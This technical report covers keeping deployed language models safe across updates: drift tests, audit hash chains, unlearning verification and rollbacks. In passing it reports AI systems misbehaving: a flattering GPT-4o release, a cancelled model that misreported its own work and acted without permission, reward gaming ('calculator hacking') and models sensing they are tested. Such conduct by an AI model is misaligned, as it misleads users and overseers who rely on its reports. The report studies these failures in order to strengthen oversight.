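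These comparisons require old versions that still run, not just their recorded scores. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers, so all versions should answer the same questions under the same conditions. If the provider has deliberately changed a rule, testers update the expected outcomes for the affected questions and keep the baseline for the rest.

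### Measuring drift in safety behaviour

The experiments on harmless training show why testers must check refusals after every patch, even when ordinary scores stay level. Testers also need to know how small a change their test can detect. In October 2026, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, published a test designed to answer that question. It measures "disposition drift", a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

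Kaplan created known amounts of drift by fine-tuning two small open models, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. This separated the effect of the harmful answers from that of fine-tuning in general. Another language model then judged the fine-tuned models' responses to three kinds of question, which tested whether they sought more power or resources than a task needed, accepted human oversight, and refused harmful requests.

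Kaplan had every version answer all the questions twice to measure the noise floor, the drift that appears when nothing has changed. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the test could reliably detect a drift as small as about 3 points in a model that almost always gave the safe answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. The 35 harmful requests could reveal only larger changes, of 11 to 23 points. A better judge would have helped little, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

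Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. At that rate, a test that detects 3.2 points with 30 questions would need about 31,000 to detect 0.1 points. Such a test is therefore much better suited to comparing December's model with January's than to checking a single small patch.

A single overall score did not show most of the change. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, but about 18 points lower on self-interest. The run had few questions on each behaviour, but a new set of self-interest questions also showed a drop, this time of 12 points.

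The larger surprise came from a setting that lets Qwen reason in writing before it answers. The table shows the change in the share of safe answers to the self-interest questions, compared with a model trained only on correct advice:

| Share of harmful advice in training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
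| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A provider that tested the 75% version only with reasoning on would have found nothing wrong. If it later turned reasoning off to save money, users would get a much less safe model. Even about 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift in that version. The model's internal activations did reveal the change, but they also shifted when Kaplan trained the model on correct advice, so a shift alone couldn't show that the change was harmful.

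Kaplan tested deliberate fine-tuning on two small models, not a sequence of deletion patches or a commercial provider's updates. Other models and kinds of revision probably also need testing with reasoning both on and off, but the size of the hidden drift may differ.

### Fresh questions

A fixed set of questions makes versions comparable, but developers gradually adapt their patches to it. Suppose engineers prepare ten versions of a patch, each with a true score of 90%, and keep the one that does best on 500 questions. If chance affects each score independently, the winner will score about 92% on average. The extra two points come from luck and would disappear on new questions. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. The previous version and the January version should answer the fresh questions too, or testers won't know whether a low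 score means a worse model or harder questions.

Recent conversations are a good source of fresh test questions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI uses them. The company takes conversations from users who allow it to use their data, removes identifying information, and has the new model write the next answer in place of the original. Another model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The new model suspected it was being tested about as rarely as it did in real use, and much less often than in ordinary safety tests.

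When the real frequency of a kind of misbehaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

Small changes were harder to predict. Of the nine categories where GPT-5.4's real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in only three. This is a serious weakness for checking patches, since most are meant to change very little. The simulation also made some large errors, so relying on its forecasts alone is dangerous. It predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available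 to the model.

Some failures will still get past all five parts, as when OpenAI released an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Certifying changes in advance

All these tests are run on a version that already exists. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that passing a fixed set of tests cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely after a further update. The proof shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens.

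A guarantee about future updates has to take account of the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate how far each weight may move before a model could fail a chosen requirement. Take a tiny classifier with two weights, $w = (2, 1)$, that flags a request $x$ as harmful when $w \cdot x$ is above zero. For a harmful request $x = (1, -1)$, the result is $2 - 1 = 1$, so the classifier flags it. If each weight may move by up to 0.3 in either direction, the worst possible result is

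$$1.7 - 1.3 = 0.4.$$

The worst result is still above zero, so every combination of weights in that range flags the request. If each weight could move by 0.5, the worst result would be zero and the guarantee would fail. When a patch would lower the first weight to 1.5, the method stops it at 1.7.

For a real network, the method carries the range of possible values through each layer and calculates the worst accuracy that any permitted weights could produce on a set of test examples. It then searches for the widest weight ranges that keep this accuracy above the required level. Because the calculation covers every combination of weights within those ranges, 50 patches that stay inside them can't add up to a larger loss than the certificate allows, a guarantee that comparing finished versions can't provide.

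Each requirement sets a permitted range for each weight, and the weight must stay where all its ranges overlap. If one requirement allows the first weight to lie between 1.7 and 2.3 and another allows 1.9 to 2.6, only 1.9 to 2.3 remains. A long series of requirements could therefore leave no room for new patches. The guarantee also covers only requests similar to the test examples, and it needs a margin for sampling error, which is about 3.9 percentage points of accuracy with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence.

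So far the method works only on small models or small parts of larger ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified changes to a whole three-layer image classifier and to a small classifier on top of a larger image network. For text, they certified changes to a single layer that detected hate speech or judged sentiment from language models' embeddings, without changing the language models themselves. The calculated ranges become looser with every layer, so the early layers of a deep network may be allowed almost no change.

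The requirement must also be something the method can calculate, such as accuracy at sorting requests into categories. The method can't yet calculate whether a model that writes free text "refuses dangerous requests in any wording". A provider could therefore use certified updates sooner for a simple safety classifier than for the chatbot it protects.

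## Version identifiers and audit trails

A model's test results describe one set of weights running with particular filters and instructions, so they are useful to a customer or regulator only if people are using that version. Outsiders therefore need a way to identify which version is in use and a trustworthy record of what the provider changed and why.

### Names that outlast the model

Software built on a hosted model calls the model by name. The name may be an alias, which the provider can point to a different version at any time, or it may identify a snapshot, which is a single fixed version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes in software that uses language models, gives the example of gpt-4o, an alias, and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a snapshot. If a program calls only the alias, its behavior can change without any edit to its code, and its owner can't later tell which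 version produced a particular answer. The catalogue recommends always specifying the snapshot and recording it with the other details of each run.

The advice to stay on a fixed version conflicts with patching. A customer who stays on the July snapshot keeps using weights from which someone might extract Anna Berg's address. The provider has to retire the snapshot or put a filter in front of it, and a filter changes what a supposedly fixed version does.

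The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model under the alias deepseek-chat since May 2024, and its release notes list ten releases under that name over nineteen months. Suppose a bank tested deepseek-chat in May 2024, built a customer service tool on it and never changed the code. By the end of 2025, the model behind the tool would have changed about every two months. The bank could have learned this from the release notes. But if it had recorded only the alias and the date with each answer, it would have to check the dates against those notes to work out which model wrote each one, and it would miss any change that DeepSeek hadn't listed.

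### What nine providers disclose

In *Silent Updates*, published in August, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders can follow such changes. They scored nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about topics such as version names, release notes, retirement policies and safety reports. They also scored seven hosts of other companies' models, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, on four further questions.

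The nine providers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23, and Meta lowest with 8. The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in its model names | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
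| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to tie an answer from the API to the version in the safety report | 0 |
| A usage policy for a specific model version | 0 |

One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access to the models. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little. The zeros are more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting them. A low score is evidence of poor public disclosure, not of unsafe models or poor internal records.

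In its system card (safety report) for GPT-5, OpenAI reports results for models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. A developer who wants to check those results finds a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07 in the programming interface (API), but OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether this is the version it tested. OpenAI's usage policies don't help identify the tested version either, because they apply to the whole service.

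A more precise model card would only partly solve the problem of matching test results to the model a customer uses. Anthropic came closest, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says that it tested the final released snapshot, and its API offers that snapshot under a fixed name. But some of the reported figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers must also trust the provider that the model name returned with each answer is accurate, since nothing in the response proves that the weights, system prompt and classifiers are the ones in the report.

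The same model can also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters that OpenAI's own service does not have. Together AI discloses how far it rounds the weights of each model, but the other six hosts do not. Rounding can undo unlearning, so deleted information may be recoverable on some hosts but not others. Hosts can also drop old versions at different times. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it for another 143 days.

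Companies that host AI models can identify each version exactly. Replicate, for example, labels each deployment with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so the hash changes if the file does. A researcher who notes the hash during a test can later request the same version, but must trust Replicate to run the file that matches the hash.

An outsider can also look for changes by testing the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a statistical test of whether a model's weights are the same as on an earlier date, and applies it to fine-tuned and pruned models and to live services. Such a test can reveal that something changed, but not whether the provider deleted an address, rounded the weights or weakened a safeguard. Customers may not be allowed to run extensive tests, since six of the nine providers have terms that ban benchmarking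 or could discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

### When a change should trigger disclosure

Providers make too many small changes to publish a full safety report on each. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty:

- *Capability triggers* require a full new safety evaluation. They apply when a benchmark score moves by more than a set amount, when refusals change significantly on a fixed set of tests, or when the model gains a dangerous ability it did not have.
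- *Drift triggers* require the provider to update its documentation. They apply when the model's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set threshold, even if no dangerous ability has appeared.
- *Component triggers* require an entry in a disclosure log within a fixed time. They apply whenever the provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, tool or similar part of the service, whatever the effect.

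The same-day filter that the hypothetical provider installed in May would set off a component trigger. The August deletion patch might not set off any trigger, because the list of components covers the software around the model but not its weights. The provider would have to disclose the patch only if it crossed one of the other two thresholds. Adding weight changes to the list would close this gap. The proposal also leaves open which earlier version the provider should compare a new one with, and comparing only with the previous version can miss a gradual decline.

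A provider that knows which prompts the regulator uses could also train the patched model to answer those as before while its behaviour changes on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they expect neither to remove the problem. Component triggers are harder to evade this way because they don't depend on a test score. However, outsiders can't see most components, so they rely on the provider to report changes honestly.

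### A log that reveals tampering

A disclosure log is more trustworthy if the provider can't quietly rewrite it. One safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash.

Suppose each monthly entry records how many of the 40 deletion requests passed their tests: 40 in June, 38 in July and 39 in August. For illustration, let the hash of entry $t$ be

$$h_t = (7h_{t-1} + m_t) \bmod 97,$$

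where $m_t$ is the number in the entry, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hash, and "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from $h_0 = 0$. The July hash, for example, is the remainder of $7 \times 40 + 38 = 318$, which is 27. Now suppose that in September the provider changes July's entry to 40 to hide the two failures:

| Month | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | Recalculated hash |
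|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| July | 38 | 27 | 40 | 29 |
| August | 39 | 34 | 39 | 48 |

If the provider changes only the entry, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets 29 for July where the log shows 27. If the provider also replaces the later hashes, the log becomes consistent again but now ends in 48. An auditor who wrote down 34 in August will notice the change. If nobody outside the company kept that number, the rewritten log will look genuine. The provider should therefore send its latest hash to a regulator, or publish it, after every patch.

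This toy hash has only 97 possible values, so a forger could easily find other entries that end in 34. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has $2^{256}$ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, apply a hash chain to model updates. Each entry contains an identifier, the type of update and the reason for it, the time $\tau_t$, and a hash $d_t$ of the changes to the weights. If $\mu_t$ stands for the descriptive details, the chain is

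$$h_t = H\big(h_{t-1} \,\|\, H(\mu_t \,\|\, d_t \,\|\, \tau_t)\big),$$

where $H$ is SHA-256 and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The log contains no training data and no weights.

They tested the system while training an adapter for a one-billion-weight model to predict film ratings. Logging one entry for each of the 1,000 training steps increased the run time from 59.6 to 63.0 seconds, or 5.7%, which is 3.4 milliseconds per step. Accuracy was 55.2% with logging and 55.4% without. In a separate unlearning run, logging made almost no difference to what the model forgot or kept.

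The team then deleted, reordered or corrupted entries in a log of 1,000, running 20 trials of each kind of tampering. The verifier caught every case in about 0.04 seconds. Its ability to detect tampering follows from how hashes work, so the trials mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

Logging should also be practical for a much larger model. Hashing the weight changes took nearly all the extra time, so the time needed depends mainly on how many weights a patch changes and how often the provider logs. A patch to all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model, stored at two bytes each, would produce 140 gigabytes of changes. At one gigabyte per second, hashing them would take less than two and a half minutes. The hypothetical provider would do this 13 times a year, and the year's log entries would occupy about 8 kilobytes.

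The harder problem is verifying that the entries were true when written. AuditableLLM assumes a provider that carries out its updates as prescribed but may later try to hide some of them. It can't detect when a company trains a model privately and then writes an entirely invented but consistent history. An auditor can check the log against the model by hashing the weight changes, but this requires access to the weights, which AuditableLLM's auditors normally lack. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, assumes a less honest provider, who can also alter the training data or fine-tune the final model to pass an auditor's checks.

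### Forged proofs of deletion

A log that reproduces the model's weights exactly may still not prove that a deletion took place. Training changes each weight by the average of the changes computed from the documents in a batch. Suppose Anna Berg's page would raise a weight by 3 units and another page would raise it by 1, for an average of 2. Two unrelated pages that would raise it by 1.5 and 2.5 also average 2, so both batches produce the same change.

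A dishonest provider could exploit this by leaving the model unchanged and replacing the first batch with the second in the training log. The log would then describe a training run that never used Anna Berg's page but produced exactly the weights the provider already had. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* and show that it works on standard models and datasets to within a small error. An auditor who replayed the logged steps would find nothing wrong, because auditors have to allow for small differences between computers.

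"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that nobody can prove from the weights alone that a model has unlearned data. The provider can only show that it followed a suitable procedure, and it has to let outsiders check that it did.

Cryptography can support that kind of check. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation was correct without revealing the data that went into it. A provider could use one to prove that it trained a model on a particular dataset without showing anyone the dataset or the model. But the proof doesn't prevent forging if the provider can still choose which documents go into each batch. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a verifiable random function to pick the batches instead. The function's output is unpredictable, and anyone can confirm that the provider used it.

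Selecting batches at random leaves a forger far fewer options. A provider that can freely choose batches of ten from 1,024 documents can search about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ possible batches for one that imitates the original. With random selection, it has only the 103 batches that come up in each pass through the data.

Near-duplicates remain a problem, because a second page with Anna Berg's address would move the weights in almost the same direction as the first. Wang and colleagues can detect such pages by comparing their effects on the weights. It is less clear what to do with them, since the second page may belong to someone who wants it kept, and people could abuse the system to remove others' data.

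The method has also been tested only on networks far smaller than language models, the largest having four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. Proving one training step on 50 examples took just under a second, and proofs take longer as the number of steps grows. The method covers only full retraining, so a provider couldn't use it for approximate monthly patches.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, are more optimistic about catching forgeries. They prove that the data points capable of imitating a deleted one are extremely rare. If $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, the volume of such points shrinks roughly as

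$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly affects the training step. If $d - r = 10$, making the allowed error ten times smaller reduces this volume by a factor of 100,000. A forger would therefore need unusual data, which an auditor might spot with statistical tests.

The result applies to data drawn at random, but a forger can search for suitable data or invent it. Text from the web also contains many near-copies, which wouldn't look unusual. The auditor would need to see the batches to test them, but providers have good reasons to keep training data private.

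A sound proof that a procedure was applied to one copy of a model does not cover other copies. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way for people to prove that they applied an unlearning step to a model on their own device, but the proof does not cover an older copy they may have kept. Similarly, a provider's proof for one version of a model does not cover its saved checkpoints. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) states that each later unlearning step must update or revoke earlier proofs, so a provider that patches a model many times must maintain the proofs as well as the model.

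### Evidence that the influence is gone

The alternative is to test the finished model. A common method is membership inference, which uses a model's loss on a record to guess whether the record was in its training data. Researchers report how well this method separates deleted records from records the model never saw. A score of 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and many researchers take this as evidence of forgetting.

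Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested the method itself in *Deletion You Can Check*. They fine-tuned small models, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of the records. The retrained models had not seen those records during fine-tuning, so they should have scored about 0.5, but one scored 0.257 on book excerpts. The comparison books came from a different population, and the score partly reflected that difference. When they compared the deleted excerpts with unused ones from the same pool, the score rose to 0.523. An auditor who used the first comparison would have rejected a genuine deletion.

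A score near 0.5 can also be mistaken for successful unlearning when the model has been ruined. On scientific abstracts, the retrained models did score near 0.5, but so did four settings of gradient ascent with a retain set that had ruined the model. Its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, had risen between 13-fold and 49-million-fold on the records it should have kept. None of the tested versions of three unlearning methods met all the criteria, which also required a change aimed at the right records and little loss of utility. The tests used small models with adapters, so the result doesn't rule out success elsewhere.

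Later updates also change the evidence of deletion. When Gulati and Wunder trained the models on 200 new records without deleting anything, the loss on the forget set changed 13% as much as it had under retraining for the abstracts, and 6% as much for the books. This is another reason to repeat old deletion tests after each patch.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want providers to be able to show each person evidence of deletion. For each answer, they subtract each token's log-probability under the patched model from its log-probability under the original model, then average over the tokens. The evidence is a large gap for the deleted answers and a small one for everything else. None of the eleven unlearning methods they tested combined this evidence with good forgetting, intact abilities and resistance to attackers who try to work out what was deleted.

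To fix this, they train the gap into the model directly until it reaches 6 for deleted answers, which makes each token in those answers about 400 times less likely on average than before. The original model then drafts every answer, and a sampler rejects drafts whose gap is too large.

This improved the measurements but weakens the evidence, because a provider that trains a model to produce a certain signal has shown only that the model can produce it. Anna Berg's address would also still be in the original weights, and the model would be using those weights to generate its answers. If the legal test is what someone could extract from the model, the provider would have gained very little.

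### What to record

Since neither kind of evidence is enough alone, a useful log should cover both the procedure and its results. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, a survey of how companies keep their models up to date, recommend recording what changed, when and why, who approved it, and how it affected the model's later behaviour. For a patch that answers legal demands, the log also needs the legal basis and the versions affected. The entry for Anna Berg's request might look like this:

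| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Demand | Request 0817, received 3 August: stop disclosing a home address and remove it from the weights |
| Legal basis | GDPR Article 17, objection to processing. A test extracted the address from the July weights |
| Affected versions | All snapshots from January to July, plus copies at two outside hosts |
| Method | Negative preference optimization with a retain set, the settings used, and hashes of the weights before and after |
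| Tests | Results for new and earlier deletions, ordinary abilities and refusals, with the number of answers and the rounding of the weights |
| Intended side effects | None |
| Approver and date | Head of model release, 28 August |
| Release | Main alias moved to the August snapshot on 29 August |
| Previous hash | The hash of the preceding entry |

The entry should give a reason for changing the weights, because many deletion requests don't require changing them. The provider can use a list of affected versions to identify which snapshots still contain the address and which hosts it has to contact. If the patch turns out to have damaged the model, engineers can use the hashes to find the exact weights it was applied to.

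The line for intended side effects matters most when a provider loosens a safeguard, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1, because it lets an auditor tell an expected test failure from an accidental one. A new filter or system prompt instruction also needs its own entry, even though the weights stay the same.

### Recording a deletion without keeping the data

A log of deletions can become a list of exactly what people wanted removed. If the log replaces Anna Berg's address with its hash, someone could still recover the address by hashing every address in the country and looking for a match. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the address before hashing, because someone who doesn't have that number can't check their guesses.

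The provider could then keep two sets of records. The permanent log would contain only the request number and the hash. A restricted store would contain her name, the test questions and the random number. While both records exist, an auditor can confirm that the hash matches the request. Once the provider erases her record from the restricted store, the hash in the log no longer reveals the address. The chain stays intact because it depends only on the permanent log.

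If the provider erases the record, however, it can no longer rerun Anna Berg's test after each patch or recognise her page when it collects text for the next model. The restricted record is personal data, though the GDPR's exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims may justify keeping a small amount for a limited time. Li, Yu and colleagues similarly suggest replacing the names of people and organisations in the log with tokens that only authorised staff can trace back. They leave for later work a full analysis of what hashes and other log details might reveal.

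Old weights can also reveal which records were deleted. When Gulati and Wunder compared models from before and after retraining, the change in loss separated deleted records from retained ones almost perfectly, with scores above 0.99 out of 1. An insider with both versions and a list of possible names could use this to guess who had asked for deletion. The guesses would often be wrong when deletions are rare. If there is one deleted record for every 100 others, a test that catches 98% of deleted records and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about one wrong flag for every correct one. At that ratio, Gulati and Wunder project that between 37% and 79% of flags would be correct.

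### How long to keep the records

The EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires companies that sign it to update a model's documentation when relevant details change, including for updated versions of the same model, and to keep the earlier documentation for ten years after placing the model on the market. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied to newly released models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

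The starting date of the retention period matters a great deal for a model that changes every month. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal. Suppose the hypothetical provider releases its model in January 2026, then issues the last patch and withdraws the model in December 2031. Under the draft, it would have had to keep all earlier documentation until December 2041. Under the final text, the period ends in January 2036, just over four years after the last patch. This assumes that the patched versions legally remain the same model.

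The commitment covers documentation, not old weights or raw test answers. AuditableLLM sets no retention period either, but suggests keeping full histories for high-risk systems and allowing shorter periods for others. A provider can delete old entries from a hash chain and still let auditors check the rest. In the earlier example, it could delete the June entry and keep only its hash, 40, and an auditor could still use that to recalculate the July and August hashes.

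## Rolling back or withdrawing a model

A provider that finds a serious fault in a revision can return the service to an earlier version (a rollback) or withdraw the model. OpenAI began a rollback on 28 April 2025, four days after it started releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The rollback was fairly simple because the previous version was acceptable. Rolling back is harder if the provider has deleted people's data since it saved the earlier version.

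### How the flattering GPT-4o passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o. Engineers fine-tuned a base model, which had only learned to predict text, on examples of ideal answers. They then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals that measured, for example, whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. Engineers often tested many small changes to this process separately, then combined them in one new version.

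The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight $w$ in the total, the scores are

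$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w.$$

Any single change that raises $w$ to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66. Two such changes together raise $w$ to 0.4 and put the flattering answer ahead, by 0.72 to 0.68.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities and personality, had experienced staff talk to the model, and checked its safety. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Finally, a small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

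The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for flattery and had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the test results and user response more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

The trial with users was a weak check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. If people rate flattery highly, their ratings distort the training and then make the result look like an improvement. But testers presumably have doubts about many versions that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI's account doesn't show how often such doubts are right.

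OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect many people.

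### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, let users volunteer for a trial phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI has since stopped at least one release for such a reason. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI cancelled a model planned for October 2026. The model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as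 saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

That is consistent with the promise, because bad behaviour outweighed an improvement elsewhere. But GPT-6.1 Astra had identifiable regressions in two areas, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a small update because a few testers felt uneasy, which was the decision it got wrong in 2025.

Evidence on public notice is also incomplete. In its safety card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI keeps a dated list of corrections, including one to the results of health tests it had run with the wrong settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* lists changes to the product by date, such as new kinds of scheduled task in August 2026. Outsiders can't tell from such lists whether OpenAI has left out a subtle change to a model's behaviour.

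### How a rollback restores deleted data

Suppose the hypothetical provider saves a checkpoint in January, carries out deletions in February and March, and then releases a faulty update in April:

| Month | Revision | Deletion requests carried out since January |
|---|---|---|
| January | Checkpoint saved | 0 |
| February | Patch for 40 deletion requests | 40 |
| March | Patch for another 40 requests | 80 |
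| April | Faulty update with no deletions | 80 |

If the provider returns to the January checkpoint, the service runs on weights that contain all the data from those 80 requests. Returning to the March checkpoint avoids this if the provider kept those weights and the fault began in April. If the April update had also included 40 deletions, returning to the March checkpoint would undo them.

The choice is worse when damage builds up over many updates. OpenAI noticed the flattery within three days, but a model might gradually stop refusing harmful requests without anyone noticing until December. If January's version were the last acceptable one, returning to it would undo 11 monthly patches and 440 deletions.

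Under the European Data Protection Board's extraction test, a provider that deletes a person's data from its current model but keeps an old checkpoint on a backup server may still be storing the data, even if nobody uses that checkpoint. But the provider also needs old versions to roll back, to detect gradual decline by comparison, and sometimes to show what caused an incident.

The provider could restore the January version and reapply the February and March patches. It would need the forget sets, which it may have discarded, and would have to test the result as a new version. Filters could hide the data from users in the meantime.

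A provider generally can't remove a faulty update by subtracting only its changes once other patches have followed it. Suppose a weight is 1.0, the April update halves it to 0.5, and a May patch halves it again to 0.25. Adding back the 0.5 that the April update removed gives 0.75, but the May patch alone would have left the weight at 0.5. Each patch's changes depend on the weights it starts from, so the provider has to undo patches in reverse order or repeat the later ones.

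### Replaying training without the deleted data

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) proposes a system that rebuilds a model's weights as they would have been if it had never been trained on the deleted data. The system adapts a technique from databases, which log each change so they can reconstruct their contents after a crash.

During training, the system writes a 32-byte record for each small batch of examples. The record contains a hash of the examples' identifiers in order, the random seed, the learning rate (which sets the size of each step), the step number, and markers for the batch's size and position. The log contains no text, but a separate list with restricted access links each hash to its examples.

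When a deletion request arrives, the system searches for near-copies of the data and adds them to the request. It then loads a checkpoint saved before training first used any of this data. It repeats the later steps in the same order, with the same seeds and learning rates, but leaves out the deleted examples and skips any step left with no examples.

Training must add up the examples' effects instead of averaging them. Suppose three examples would raise a weight by 3, 1 and 2 units, for a total of 6. Removing the first leaves 3, because the other two contribute the same amounts as before. With averaging, removing one example would raise each remaining example's share from a third to a half, so filtering the old batches could give a different result from the intended training run.

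The system can undo recent changes without replay because it stores the bitwise difference between the weights before and after each of the last few steps. If four bits of a weight change from 0110 to 0101, the stored difference is 0011, which marks the two bits that changed. Flipping those bits again restores 0110 exactly, whereas subtracting ordinary numbers could leave small rounding errors.

Undoing a training step also removes what the model learned from every other example in it, so the provider must then train the model on those examples again. The stored difference in weights can also reverse a deletion. Anyone who has the March weights and the difference made by the March patch can rebuild February's weights, including the deleted data. The provider therefore has to destroy the difference to make the deletion final, which means giving up the ability to use it for a rollback. Keeping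 the difference for a week or two would have covered the GPT-4o fault, but not damage that takes months to appear.

Separate adapters for different groups of customers avoid much of this. But deleting an adapter removes its changes exactly only if the main weights stayed frozen during its training and nobody merged it into them.

The system uses approximate unlearning for urgent requests that none of these methods can satisfy in time. It then tests the resulting model for leaks and uses exact replay instead if the model fails the test. It records every request in a signed entry in a permanent record, which lists the data covered, the method, the test results and the identifiers of the files involved.

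### What exact replay costs

The log is tiny compared with the checkpoints and stored differences. Abdullah X gives these estimates for two sizes of model:

| What the provider stores | 1.3 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint, including the optimizer's state | 13 GB | 130 GB |
| Weights only | 2.6 GB | 26 GB |
| Difference made by one step, before compression | 2.6 GB | 26 GB |
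| Log of 800,000 batches | 25.6 MB | Depends on the number of batches |
| All adapters | Well under 1 GB | Well under 1 GB |

Exact replay requires both the weights and the optimizer's state, which is the running information used to set the size of the next training step. Storing sixteen differences for the larger model would take 416 GB, or roughly 250 to 375 GB after compression, and reversing the optimizer's state too would take more space.

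If the data to be forgotten appeared only after the latest checkpoint, the replay takes at most the time needed to run the steps between two checkpoints. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and ten seconds per step, that is under three hours.

Data from the original training run can appear anywhere, which makes replay much more expensive. If a request covers $k$ documents at random positions, the provider must go back to before the earliest one, so the expected share of the run it has to repeat is

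$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

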